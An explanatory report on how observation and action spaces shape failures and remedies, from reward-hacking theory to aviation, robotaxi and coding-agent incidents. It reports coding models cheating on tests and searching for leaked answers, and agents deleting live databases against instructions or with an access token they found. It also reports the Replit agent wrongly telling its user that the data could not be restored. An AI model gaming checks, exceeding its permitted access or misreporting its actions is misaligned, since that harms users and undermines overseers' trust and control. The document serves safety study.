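Greater ability did no harm in one version of Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which earned points, so a less capable agent would have done worse on both measures. But longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, so the "no" in that row of the table seems to hold only for network size.

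Some Riverraid agents also exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start of a level while the game went on. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected behaviour, separates flawed rewards from environments that fail to enforce the limits their developers intended. This distinction helps designers choose a remedy. They can fix the Riverraid bug without changing the reward. But the average-speed reward would favour keeping cars off the highway even in a perfect simulator, so a limit on the policy's actions would have to block every way of doing that.

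### When is a flawed reward safe to maximize?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when raising a proxy reward can lower the true one. They call two rewards hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two rewards. Switching from π to π′ then raises one total and lowers the other. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and a better proxy score can never mean a worse true score.

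In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room adds 1 to the true reward, but the designers' proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The proxy and true rewards are a hackable pair because switching from the other two rooms to the attic raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

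Now suppose a small battery limits the robot to one room:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen | 0 | 1 |

The two rewards don't rank any of these policies in opposite orders, so the limit has made the proxy reward unhackable. But if the robot can also toss a coin to choose between cleaning the attic and doing nothing, it earns half a point on average on each reward. Always cleaning the bedroom earns 0 on the proxy reward and 1 on the true reward, so switching from that to the coin toss raises the proxy reward and halves the true one.

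The effect of a smaller space depends on which policies it removes, as in the count of the robot arm's policies. A robot with only two policies, "clean the attic" and "clean the bedroom and the kitchen", has fewer choices than the robot with the small battery, yet its rewards are hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for the set of all stochastic policies, i.e. those that may choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only in trivial cases. Either they rank all policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same value. The argument is roughly as follows:

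1. Describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less if the task discounts them. The expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so it is linear in the frequencies.
2. A designer can adjust a stochastic policy's probabilities slightly in any direction, and this allows a slight shift of the frequencies in any direction.
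3. Unless the case is trivial, the two rewards increase fastest in different directions. Some small shift then raises one and lowers the other.

The same holds if we consider only policies that are nearly deterministic, or only those that come close to the best possible score. This is a problem for designers who hope to make a flawed reward safe by deleting actions. If they remove one of five actions, the policy can still choose randomly among the other four, so the theorem applies to the smaller task. The deletion makes the rewards unhackable only if both now rank the remaining policies identically, or if one gives them all the same score. For example, if the robot can only clean the attic or do nothing, the two rewards are equal for every policy.

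Removing an observation is different because it forces the policy to act the same way in two states. The designer can then no longer adjust the policy in every direction, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite policy sets that are restricted enough to escape the theorem, and only one of them allows a non-trivial unhackable pair.

For a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies of a finite task, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist if the policies behave differently. The proof starts from the true reward and gradually changes it towards one that reverses the order of two policies. Just before the reversal, the reward ranks the two policies equally and has not reversed the order of any others, so it is unhackable. This proves that a safe proxy exists, but the designers may be using a different one.

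The definition is strict because it counts reversals that training is very unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to learn to solve climate change, which would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one. Hackable rewards therefore don't always lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) later applied the definition to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a corrected reward. It proves that the corrected reward is unhackable for this pair, but the proof doesn't cover other policies that training might produce.

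### Files as observations, tools as actions

The same problem affects language models that write code, because developers often reward them for passing tests. A program around the model, called a harness, carries out the model's tool calls and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. The model's observations are the files, messages and command outputs it can read, and its actions are the tool calls it can make. One of the tools usually runs any command the model writes, so nobody can list every possible action or check each one in advance.

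*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models exploit tests. It altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. If a function should return 4, for example, the altered test might require 5, or both 4 and 5. The instructions are to follow the specification, so a model can pass only by cheating.

One set of tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in large software projects, and had 349 tasks in each version. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks with one altered answer and 54% of the tasks with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of short programming problems with one altered answer. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

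#### Restricting access to the tests

In the standard set-up, models could read and edit the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero. But the models also solved fewer of the original tasks, presumably because tests often specify details that a written description omits.

Making the tests read-only removes an action but keeps the observation, since the model can still read the tests but can't edit them. This restored honest performance and stopped models from editing the tests, but they could still write code that treated the tests as special cases instead of solving the problem. The restriction therefore worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, and less well for models such as GPT-5 and o3, which cheated in more varied ways.

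Two other comparisons show the same trade-off between usefulness and cheating. Letting models resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised their average success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, and their cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. Giving them more tools also increased honest success and cheating on the SWE-bench tasks. But on the short problems, most models cheated more with the extra tools even when their honest performance fell. Zhong and colleagues suspect that developers had trained these models mostly with tools, and that this made them more inclined to cheat when given tools.

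#### An option to stop

In the standard set-up, a model that failed an impossible task received feedback and had to keep trying until it ran out of turns. It had no honest way to finish early. Zhong and colleagues added one by telling models to submit a flag for human intervention if they found errors in the task. Submitting the flag ended the attempt.

On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, adding this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original tasks fell only slightly. A designer who considers only removing actions would miss this remedy, which resembles the cancel option that the warehouse robot with the failing shelf bracket lacked.

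The models also received an instruction about when to use the flag, and wording alone can greatly change how often models cheat. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest, which told models to stop and explain any flawed test. o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. But the SWE-bench experiment already used similarly strict instructions, and GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the tasks when it didn't have the flag. So being able to end the task probably helped beyond the effect of the wording.

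### How often do current models cheat?

The models in that study date from 2025. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed the cheating rates of 20 models on ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating here means tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent assigned to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

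The table combines rates from Gray Swan's page and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

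Among current models tested on the same scenarios, the highest rate in the table is nearly 80 times the lowest, so how developers train a model can matter a great deal even when its tasks stay the same. This comparison is more useful than comparing GPT-5's 54% with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%, which can't measure progress because Gray Swan's tasks have honest solutions.

Cheating rates also depend on the kind of task. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Some models searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the task. In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying until it ran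 code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert.

### Removing shortcuts from training

Developers also restrict what coding models can reach during training. A typical training task uses a real bug that programmers have since fixed, and rewards the model if its code passes the tests for that fix. If the model can still read the published fix, training may reward it for finding that fix instead of repairing the bug itself.

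Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, measured how often such shortcuts occurred before they changed the environment.

| Shortcut | Rate before the change | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the project's version history | 4.6–20.5% | Hide earlier and later versions until grading |
| Downloading the fix | 1.9% | Block the network with a firewall the agent can't alter |
| Editing the tests | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits |

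These figures show how common the shortcuts were, but not how well the changes work against new ones, and Du and colleagues say they can't guarantee robustness to every strategy. They also found that in 2.5% of cases the grading program itself applied the official fix. The reward then didn't depend on the agent's work, and limiting the agent's observations or actions can't correct that.

Developers can also miss leaks when they clean an environment by hand. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) therefore used a separate agent that tried to cheat, tightened the restrictions based on what the agent found, and ran the agent again under the new restrictions. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes blocking rules based on cheating that its developers had observed. When a rule blocks an operation, the agent receives a message explaining the block and can continue the task. The rules leave legitimate software packages available.

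Restrictions like these can also block honest work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that agents can find the fix if the network is open, but closing it limits what they can do. Of the problems it lists in training environments, 60 involve leaked answers or similar grading information, 14 involve solutions that agents could recover from places such as old project files, and 23 involve honest work that a safeguard blocked or results that the agent couldn't see.

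#### Blocked models still look for answers

Blocking a shortcut doesn't necessarily stop a model from trying to use it. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested coding models on 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, with the later fixes removed from the projects' histories, the files made read-only and the network blocked. Nearly every model still looked for an existing answer, usually after its honest attempts had stalled. Some searched well beyond the project's own files, even though there was nothing to find.

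Gui believes the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. If so, closing leaks during training could prevent the habit from forming, whereas closing them later only stops it from working. The experiment doesn't establish this, because Gui tested finished models and didn't compare models trained with and without leaks.

The attempts were more common on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found the same pattern for most of the five models it tested in text-based games. Restrictions that make honest work harder, such as hiding useful tests, could therefore lead to more attempts. In contrast, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easier tasks. But none of their altered tasks had an honest solution, and a model may need to understand a complicated project even to cheat on it.

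#### Seeing another agent cheat

Seeing each other's work can matter as much to agents' behavior as access to the answers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents, which were based on six frontier models and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, compared with 94% after seeing a cheat that had been accepted.

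Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. There, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

An agent's memory of its own cheating can have a similar effect. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, when models kept a memory across games, cheating tended to recur once it had started. Designers who find a cheat should consider deleting it from shared records and the agent's memory, instead of only marking it as wrong. Deletion alone would not prevent all cheating, since a third of Vaid's agents cheated without having seen an example.

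## What was changed after failures of deployed systems?

After serious failures, companies and regulators have mostly limited what the system may do, and less often improved what it observes. Boeing made both kinds of change to the 737 MAX. The effect of such changes is seldom measured, because most of the failures were rare.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Engineers wrote the 737 MAX's flight software by hand, so training played no part in its failure. The aircraft has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall, these engines make the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. Boeing therefore added MCAS, a function that tilts the horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down. MCAS acted when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle,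 but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines one in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), describes how a single faulty sensor could lead to repeated commands:

1. The sensor reads too high, and MCAS tilts the stabilizer nose-down.
2. The pilot presses a switch to tilt it back.
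3. When the pilot releases the switch, MCAS resets.
4. Five seconds later the reading is still too high, so MCAS acts again.

Each MCAS command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its position. If MCAS tilts the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reverses only 2, it is 3 degrees out of place after six rounds, although no single command moved it that far. Eventually the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator, the hinged surface that the control column moves.

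Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure if the stabilizer moved on its own. This order did not change what the controller observed or which actions it could take. The second crash came four months later. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the order and required new flight software as well as new procedures. The FAA now also insisted that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

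Boeing made three main changes to MCAS:

| Fault | Change |
|---|---|
| One sensor could set off MCAS | The software compares both sensors and rejects their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could act again after every reset | It acts once, and can act again only after the angle has returned to a low value |
| Repeated commands added up | It stops at a stabilizer position that leaves the pilots enough control with the column alone |

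The comparison gave the software another observation, and the other two changes limited its actions. The one-activation rule also requires the software to store whether it has already acted on the current high reading.

Comparing two sensors reveals that one is wrong but not which one. According to Sassofia (2020), an aviation training company, the software therefore switches off MCAS and the related speed trim function for the rest of the flight when the readings disagree. The comparison can't detect an error if both sensors are wrong by similar amounts, but the limits on MCAS's actions still hold, so the pilots would face one nose-down movement that they could counter. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* argues that surprisingly little in MCAS had to change to make it harmless when wrongly triggered.

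The drawback is that the aircraft loses a function whenever the sensors disagree. This loss seems small. Leeham News describes MCAS and speed trim as helpful but unnecessary for flying the aircraft. The FAA says the 737 MAX would not meet its rules without MCAS, but the rules at issue concern how the control column feels in situations that airliners normally avoid. Tests confirmed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour complied with the rules even with MCAS off.

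Boeing also made the two flight computers check each other's stabilizer commands, since a fault inside a computer could move the stabilizer even if both sensors worked. It fixed the warning that tells pilots when the sensors disagree, which had worked only on aircraft with an optional display. The FAA's review took more than 22 months and drew on over 4,000 hours of company flight and simulator testing. Engineers could cause sensor failures on purpose in these tests, so the tests provide much better evidence about the redesign than the same number of hours of uneventful flight would.

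### Cruise and the decision to pull over

In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the next lane, where a driverless car operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit her. Lincoln Daily News' *GM's Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after crash involving pedestrian* reports that the car then dragged her while trying to pull over.

Exponent, an engineering firm that reconstructed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. A camera on the car showed the pedestrian's legs, but the software didn't keep track of them, so the part of the program that chose the next action did not receive this information.

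Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback, because a car that stops in its lane can cause another crash, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. The recall covered the software in 950 vehicles. The US road safety regulator NHTSA quotes the company as saying that the collision detection software could make the car attempt to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". The update changed when the car pulls over and when it stays where it is. It added no sensor, and the car could still pull over in other circumstances.

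This kind of rule depends on the software recognising the dangerous case. If it again misclassifies a frontal impact as a side impact, the car may move again. A rule that kept the car still after every collision would avoid this problem, but cars would then block traffic after minor scrapes.

It is hard to say how well the update worked. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million miles or more, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Even at one per 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Cruise never had the chance to collect that evidence. It had paused its driverless fleet in October 2023, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, and installed the update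 in test cars with a human supervisor. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before driverless passenger service had resumed.

### Waymo and the freeway ban

Waymo's driverless cars have cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In 2026 some of them nevertheless drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. This led to a recall in June (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

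After the recall, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction applies to both passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year.

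Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One of the faults still had no fix at the end of November.

A limit on where a car may drive, such as a ban on freeways, restricts both its actions and its observations. The car can't take any action that would put it on a freeway. It also stops receiving observations that occur only there, such as a closed lane with traffic passing at full speed, so its policy no longer has to handle them. The car needs only a map and its own position to obey the ban. The ban works even if the software can't recognise a closure, which makes it useful while there is no reliable fix.

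The car also needs less distance to stop on slower roads, which makes some mistakes easier to correct. But city streets have roadworks too, and police officers direct traffic there by hand. The ban removes the situations behind the freeway recall but only some of those behind the other recall. Passengers must also make long trips on slower roads or find another way to travel. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the ban will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems.

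*Fortune* reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles. Waymo also says that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. But the overall crash rate can be low even if one rare situation remains dangerous, and in a construction zone the people at risk are workers on foot. The state acted on the hazard before anyone was hurt, so the lack of injuries does not settle whether the ban was reasonable.

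### Should a car drive by cameras alone?

Most of the remedies in this section removed actions, but Tesla removed an observation to make its cars drive better. In 2021 it began removing radar from its cars and changing its driver assistance software to use cameras alone. The most advanced version of that software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and brakes by itself, but a human driver has to supervise it.

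Tesla's main reason for removing radar was that radar and cameras sometimes disagree. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argued in 2021 that cameras were more precise and that it was better to concentrate on them than to combine the two. Andrej Karpathy, who then led the company's AI work, gave the example that radar could mistake a bridge for a stationary obstacle, making the car brake unnecessarily. Tesla also points out that people drive by sight, on roads designed for human eyes.

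Choosing how to combine two sensors involves a trade-off. Suppose a camera misses 2% of stopped vehicles and a radar independently misses 10%. The camera also reports one nonexistent obstacle per 1,000 kilometres, and the radar reports five, never in the same place as the camera's.

| The car brakes when | Stopped vehicles missed | Needless braking per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| the camera reports an obstacle | 2% | 1 |
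| either sensor does | 0.2% | 6 |
| both sensors do | 11.8% | 0 |

Adding radar under either simple rule improves one column and worsens the other. If a low sun makes the camera miss 40% of stopped vehicles, though, a car that brakes on either sensor's report misses 4%. Such conditions are the case for more sensors, since fog and glare that blind a camera affect radar much less. Radar also measures speed directly. A controller could give radar more weight in poor visibility and less under bridges if it learned in training when to trust each sensor, but the experiments with extra inputs showed that controllers do not always learn this.

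Some of Tesla's engineers may have disagreed with the decision. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the website Electrek, says that some warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. It adds that Musk later conceded in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no available radar was good enough. This evidence is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the regulator's own documents.

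#### Did removing radar stop the needless braking?

Complaints to NHTSA suggest that Tesla's move away from radar did not reduce unnecessary braking. In February 2022 the agency opened an investigation after 354 complaints in nine months about Teslas that braked hard for no reason. FenderBender's *NHTSA Opens Investigation Into Tesla 'Phantom Braking' Complaints* (2022) notes that complaints had risen as Tesla moved away from radar. But press coverage may also have led more drivers to complain, and complaints can't show how often the same cars would have braked with radar.

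NHTSA closed its investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla vehicles in June 2026. By then it covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, with no crashes or injuries, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) gives the low demonstrated hazard as a reason for closing it. If needless braking is mostly a nuisance and failing to detect a stopped vehicle can kill, a designer should accept a good deal of needless braking to avoid such failures.

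#### The investigation into poor visibility

A separate investigation, opened in October 2024, concerns crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, with one death and one injury. FSD includes software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software gave no warning until immediately before impact, if at all. In some, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

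Tesla started work on an update to this software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It has also announced a more direct way of reading the camera sensors, which it says eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced this method or in which cars. The agency suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting of crashes.

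In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which usually comes before a decision to seek a recall or close the case. The case covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July the agency sent Tesla 24 questions in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. It also asked why Tesla changed a warning about poor visibility from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

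In August, in the latest official step, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer one of the questions, about changes Tesla made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility and whether they made the software miss more real hazards. This is the trade-off in the table, and the answer could show how Tesla handled it after giving up radar.

The dispute depends partly on whether a camera-only car can detect when poor visibility is limiting its cameras. If it can, it could slow down in fog, and the lack of radar would reduce its speed more than its safety. The nine crashes are evidence that FSD could not always do this. They don't show that radar would have prevented them, or how often cars with radar crash in the same conditions. Waymo's cars have the additional sensors and still entered closed lanes. This doesn't resolve the dispute either, because the cars seem to have failed to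 respond correctly to signs and barriers, a problem radar would do little to solve.

### Coding agents with access to live systems

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a browser-based programming company. The agent could read his instructions, the code and the results of its own commands. It could also change the application's live database. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored.

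The instruction was only text among the agent's observations. It made the deletion less likely, perhaps, but left the command available. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes:

- Separate databases for development and production, so that the agent's experiments no longer touch live data.
- A mode in which the agent can discuss and plan but cannot change the code.
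- A requirement that the agent search Replit's documentation, where it could have learned that the data was recoverable.
- An easier way to restore an earlier version.

The first two changes limit actions, and the documentation search adds an observation. But an agent without access to live data may be unable to reproduce a fault that only real customers' records cause, and an agent in planning mode cannot test its plan. A harmful change can still reach the production database if somebody publishes it without checking.

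#### Deletion with somebody else's key

In a similar accident in April 2026, an agent gained an action that nobody meant to give it. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, described the accident publicly. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It searched other files and found an access token, a kind of digital key, for the hosting company Railway. Someone had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the holder to delete stored data. The agent used it to delete what it took to be test data, but was actually the production database and the backups stored with it.

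When an agent can run commands, observing a key also gives it new actions, which a designer will miss by listing only the agent's official tools. Railway recovered the data and changed the deletion command the agent had used so that it takes effect only after a delay. The agent can still order a deletion, but a person has time to cancel it.

#### Least privilege

The usual safeguard is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The operations that a program's credentials permit should match those its task needs as closely as possible, because any extra ones add risk without helping with the task.

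An agent repairing a web page in a test environment might need to read the code, edit it and run tests. It does not need to delete a database, so its key should not allow that. At PocketOS, a key that could only manage web addresses would have made the agent's mistake harmless, whatever the agent believed it was deleting.

The rule is harder to follow for agents than for ordinary programs, because developers often can't say in advance what an open-ended task will need. They may be tempted to give the agent all of the user's access. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had deleted and recreated part of a live system two months earlier, interrupting a cloud service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed the access settings rather than the agent, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than intended. It then required a second person to review access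 to live systems. This takes staff time, but it allows necessary changes that a fixed ban would block.

#### When an instruction drops out of memory

Text instructions can also fail because the agent loses them. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It had done this with a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program shortened its record of the conversation to make room, and by her account this removed the instruction. The agent began deleting emails and ignored the messages she sent from her phone, so she had to run to the computer to stop it.

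Afterwards the agent wrote the rule into a file that it keeps between conversations. This restores the missing observation, but the agent still has to read the file and obey it. An email account that only lets the agent apply a "delete?" label would enforce the rule even if the agent forgot it. The user would have to confirm the deletions herself, which is some of the work she wanted to avoid.

### Comparing the remedies

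| Case | Observation added | Action limited | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Second sensor compared with the first | One activation, bounded stabilizer position | MCAS and speed trim lost when sensors disagree |
| Cruise | None | No pulling over after some collisions | A stopped car may block traffic |
| Waymo ban | None | No freeway driving | Freeway rides lost |
| Tesla update | Better detection of poor visibility | None | Possibly more false warnings |
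| Replit | Search of the documentation | Separate database, planning mode | Less access to live data |
| Railway | None | Deletion delayed | Unwanted data kept for longer |

Adding an observation helped most clearly where the designers also specified a safe response to it. When the 737 MAX's sensors disagree, the software can switch off MCAS and the aircraft still flies. A car at speed needs its vision, so when a camera is blinded it has to slow down or hand over to the driver, and a warning just before impact leaves no time for either.

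Relying on pilots or agents to follow instructions failed repeatedly. The FAA's revised procedure did not prevent the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and Lemkin's and Yue's agents did what they had been told not to do. The pilots had seconds to diagnose a confusing emergency, so their situation was very different from the agents'. But in each case the system could still take the dangerous action, and safety depended on the pilots or the agent responding correctly every time.

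Limits on actions are also quicker to impose. California barred Waymo from freeways six days after the incident on Route 101, long before anyone could have shown that the cars recognised closures reliably. The drawbacks of a limit, such as rides not offered or work the agent can't do, are usually visible at once, which creates pressure to lift it. Better observations could eventually justify lifting it, as a working closure detector might for Waymo.

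Harm can be made reversible in software, which is mostly not possible with vehicles. Backups and delayed deletion protect against unforeseen mistakes without removing any of the agent's useful actions. They work only if the agent can't reach them. At PocketOS, the command that deleted the database also deleted the backups stored beside it.

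## How can a designer test whether the spaces are at fault?

A designer can test whether the observation or action space caused a failure in four steps:

1. Check whether any policy with these inputs and outputs could succeed.
2. Change one input while holding the others fixed, and see whether the action changes.
3. Retrain without that input.
4. Score every version on the true outcome in changed conditions.

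A designer cannot tell from a low score alone why a controller performs badly. *FARL* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model designs a controller's observations, reward and training. The paper lists three possible causes of a low score. The reward may encourage the wrong behaviour, the observations may lack something useful, or the learning algorithm may be unable to use them.

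### Could any policy succeed?

The designer has a person or a planner (a program that searches through possible sequences of actions) attempt the task using only the controller's inputs and outputs. A person should see the same readings at the same rate as the controller and have the same commands. If the attempt fails, the designer repeats it, this time giving the person or planner a full view of the state.

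| With the controller's inputs | With the full state | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Not needed | Reward, data, training, or an input that misleads training |
| Fails | Succeeds | Something missing from the observations |
| Fails | Fails | The actions, or a task that is impossible |

If a person or a planner is given the same observations and actions as the learned controller, success is stronger evidence than failure, because a person may react too slowly and a planner may search badly. In Xu and colleagues' pole experiment, for example, a conventional controller recovered from small tilts using a view with which the learned policy had failed. This suggested that the training was at fault.

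Inputs can contain enough information for a task and still be hard to learn from. In *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated arm had to reach targets using only its joint angles and the target's position. These determine the right movement, yet the policy needed 150 to 200 million training steps to reach 80% of targets. Adding the hand's position, which the policy could have worked out from the joint angles, raised the success rate to 96%. A deeper network did not help, so the network's size was probably not the problem.

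If the limited person or planner succeeds, the designer can change the reward and the observations separately. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, kept the learning algorithm fixed and had a language model rewrite the observations, the reward or both. In a grid game where the agent had to place one object beside another, it succeeded 19% of the time with new rewards alone and 99% with both changed. A robot arm tracking a moving point succeeded 0% of the time with new observations alone, 70% with new rewards alone and 45% with both. The game agent needed better observations, but the arm did best when only the reward changed.

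### Does the policy use the input?

The second test compares the policy's actions before and after a change to one input, as Delfosse and colleagues did when they hid the opponent's paddle in Pong. If changing an input that should not matter changes the action, the policy relies on that input. If the action stays the same when an important input changes, the policy may have failed to learn from that input, or it may get the same information elsewhere. The policy for a car with two speed sensors might not respond to a change in either one alone, so the designer should also change them together. A causal diagram can show which inputs could substitute for each other.

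Replacing an input with random values shows whether a trained policy uses it, but the task may not require every input the policy uses. Kim and Ha gave a simulated hopping robot its horizontal position, which it doesn't need for hopping, and the extra input greatly slowed its learning. When they replaced this input with random values in one trained policy, the score fell from 2,685 to 983. A designer who saw that drop could easily conclude, wrongly, that the input was essential.

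### Why retrain?

Removing an input from a finished policy can cause distribution shift. The random positions gave the hopping robot combinations of readings that did not occur in training. Setting the removed input to zero can cause the same problem if zero has a meaning, such as "the tray is empty".

Removing an action has a similar effect. Suppose a policy moves fast with probability 0.90, slowly with 0.04 and not at all with 0.06. Without "move fast", the probability of moving slowly rises to 0.4 and that of not moving rises to 0.6. Training may not have tuned the balance between these two actions, because the policy rarely took either. The slower machine will also reach situations that the old policy seldom met, so the designer has to retrain before judging the smaller action space.

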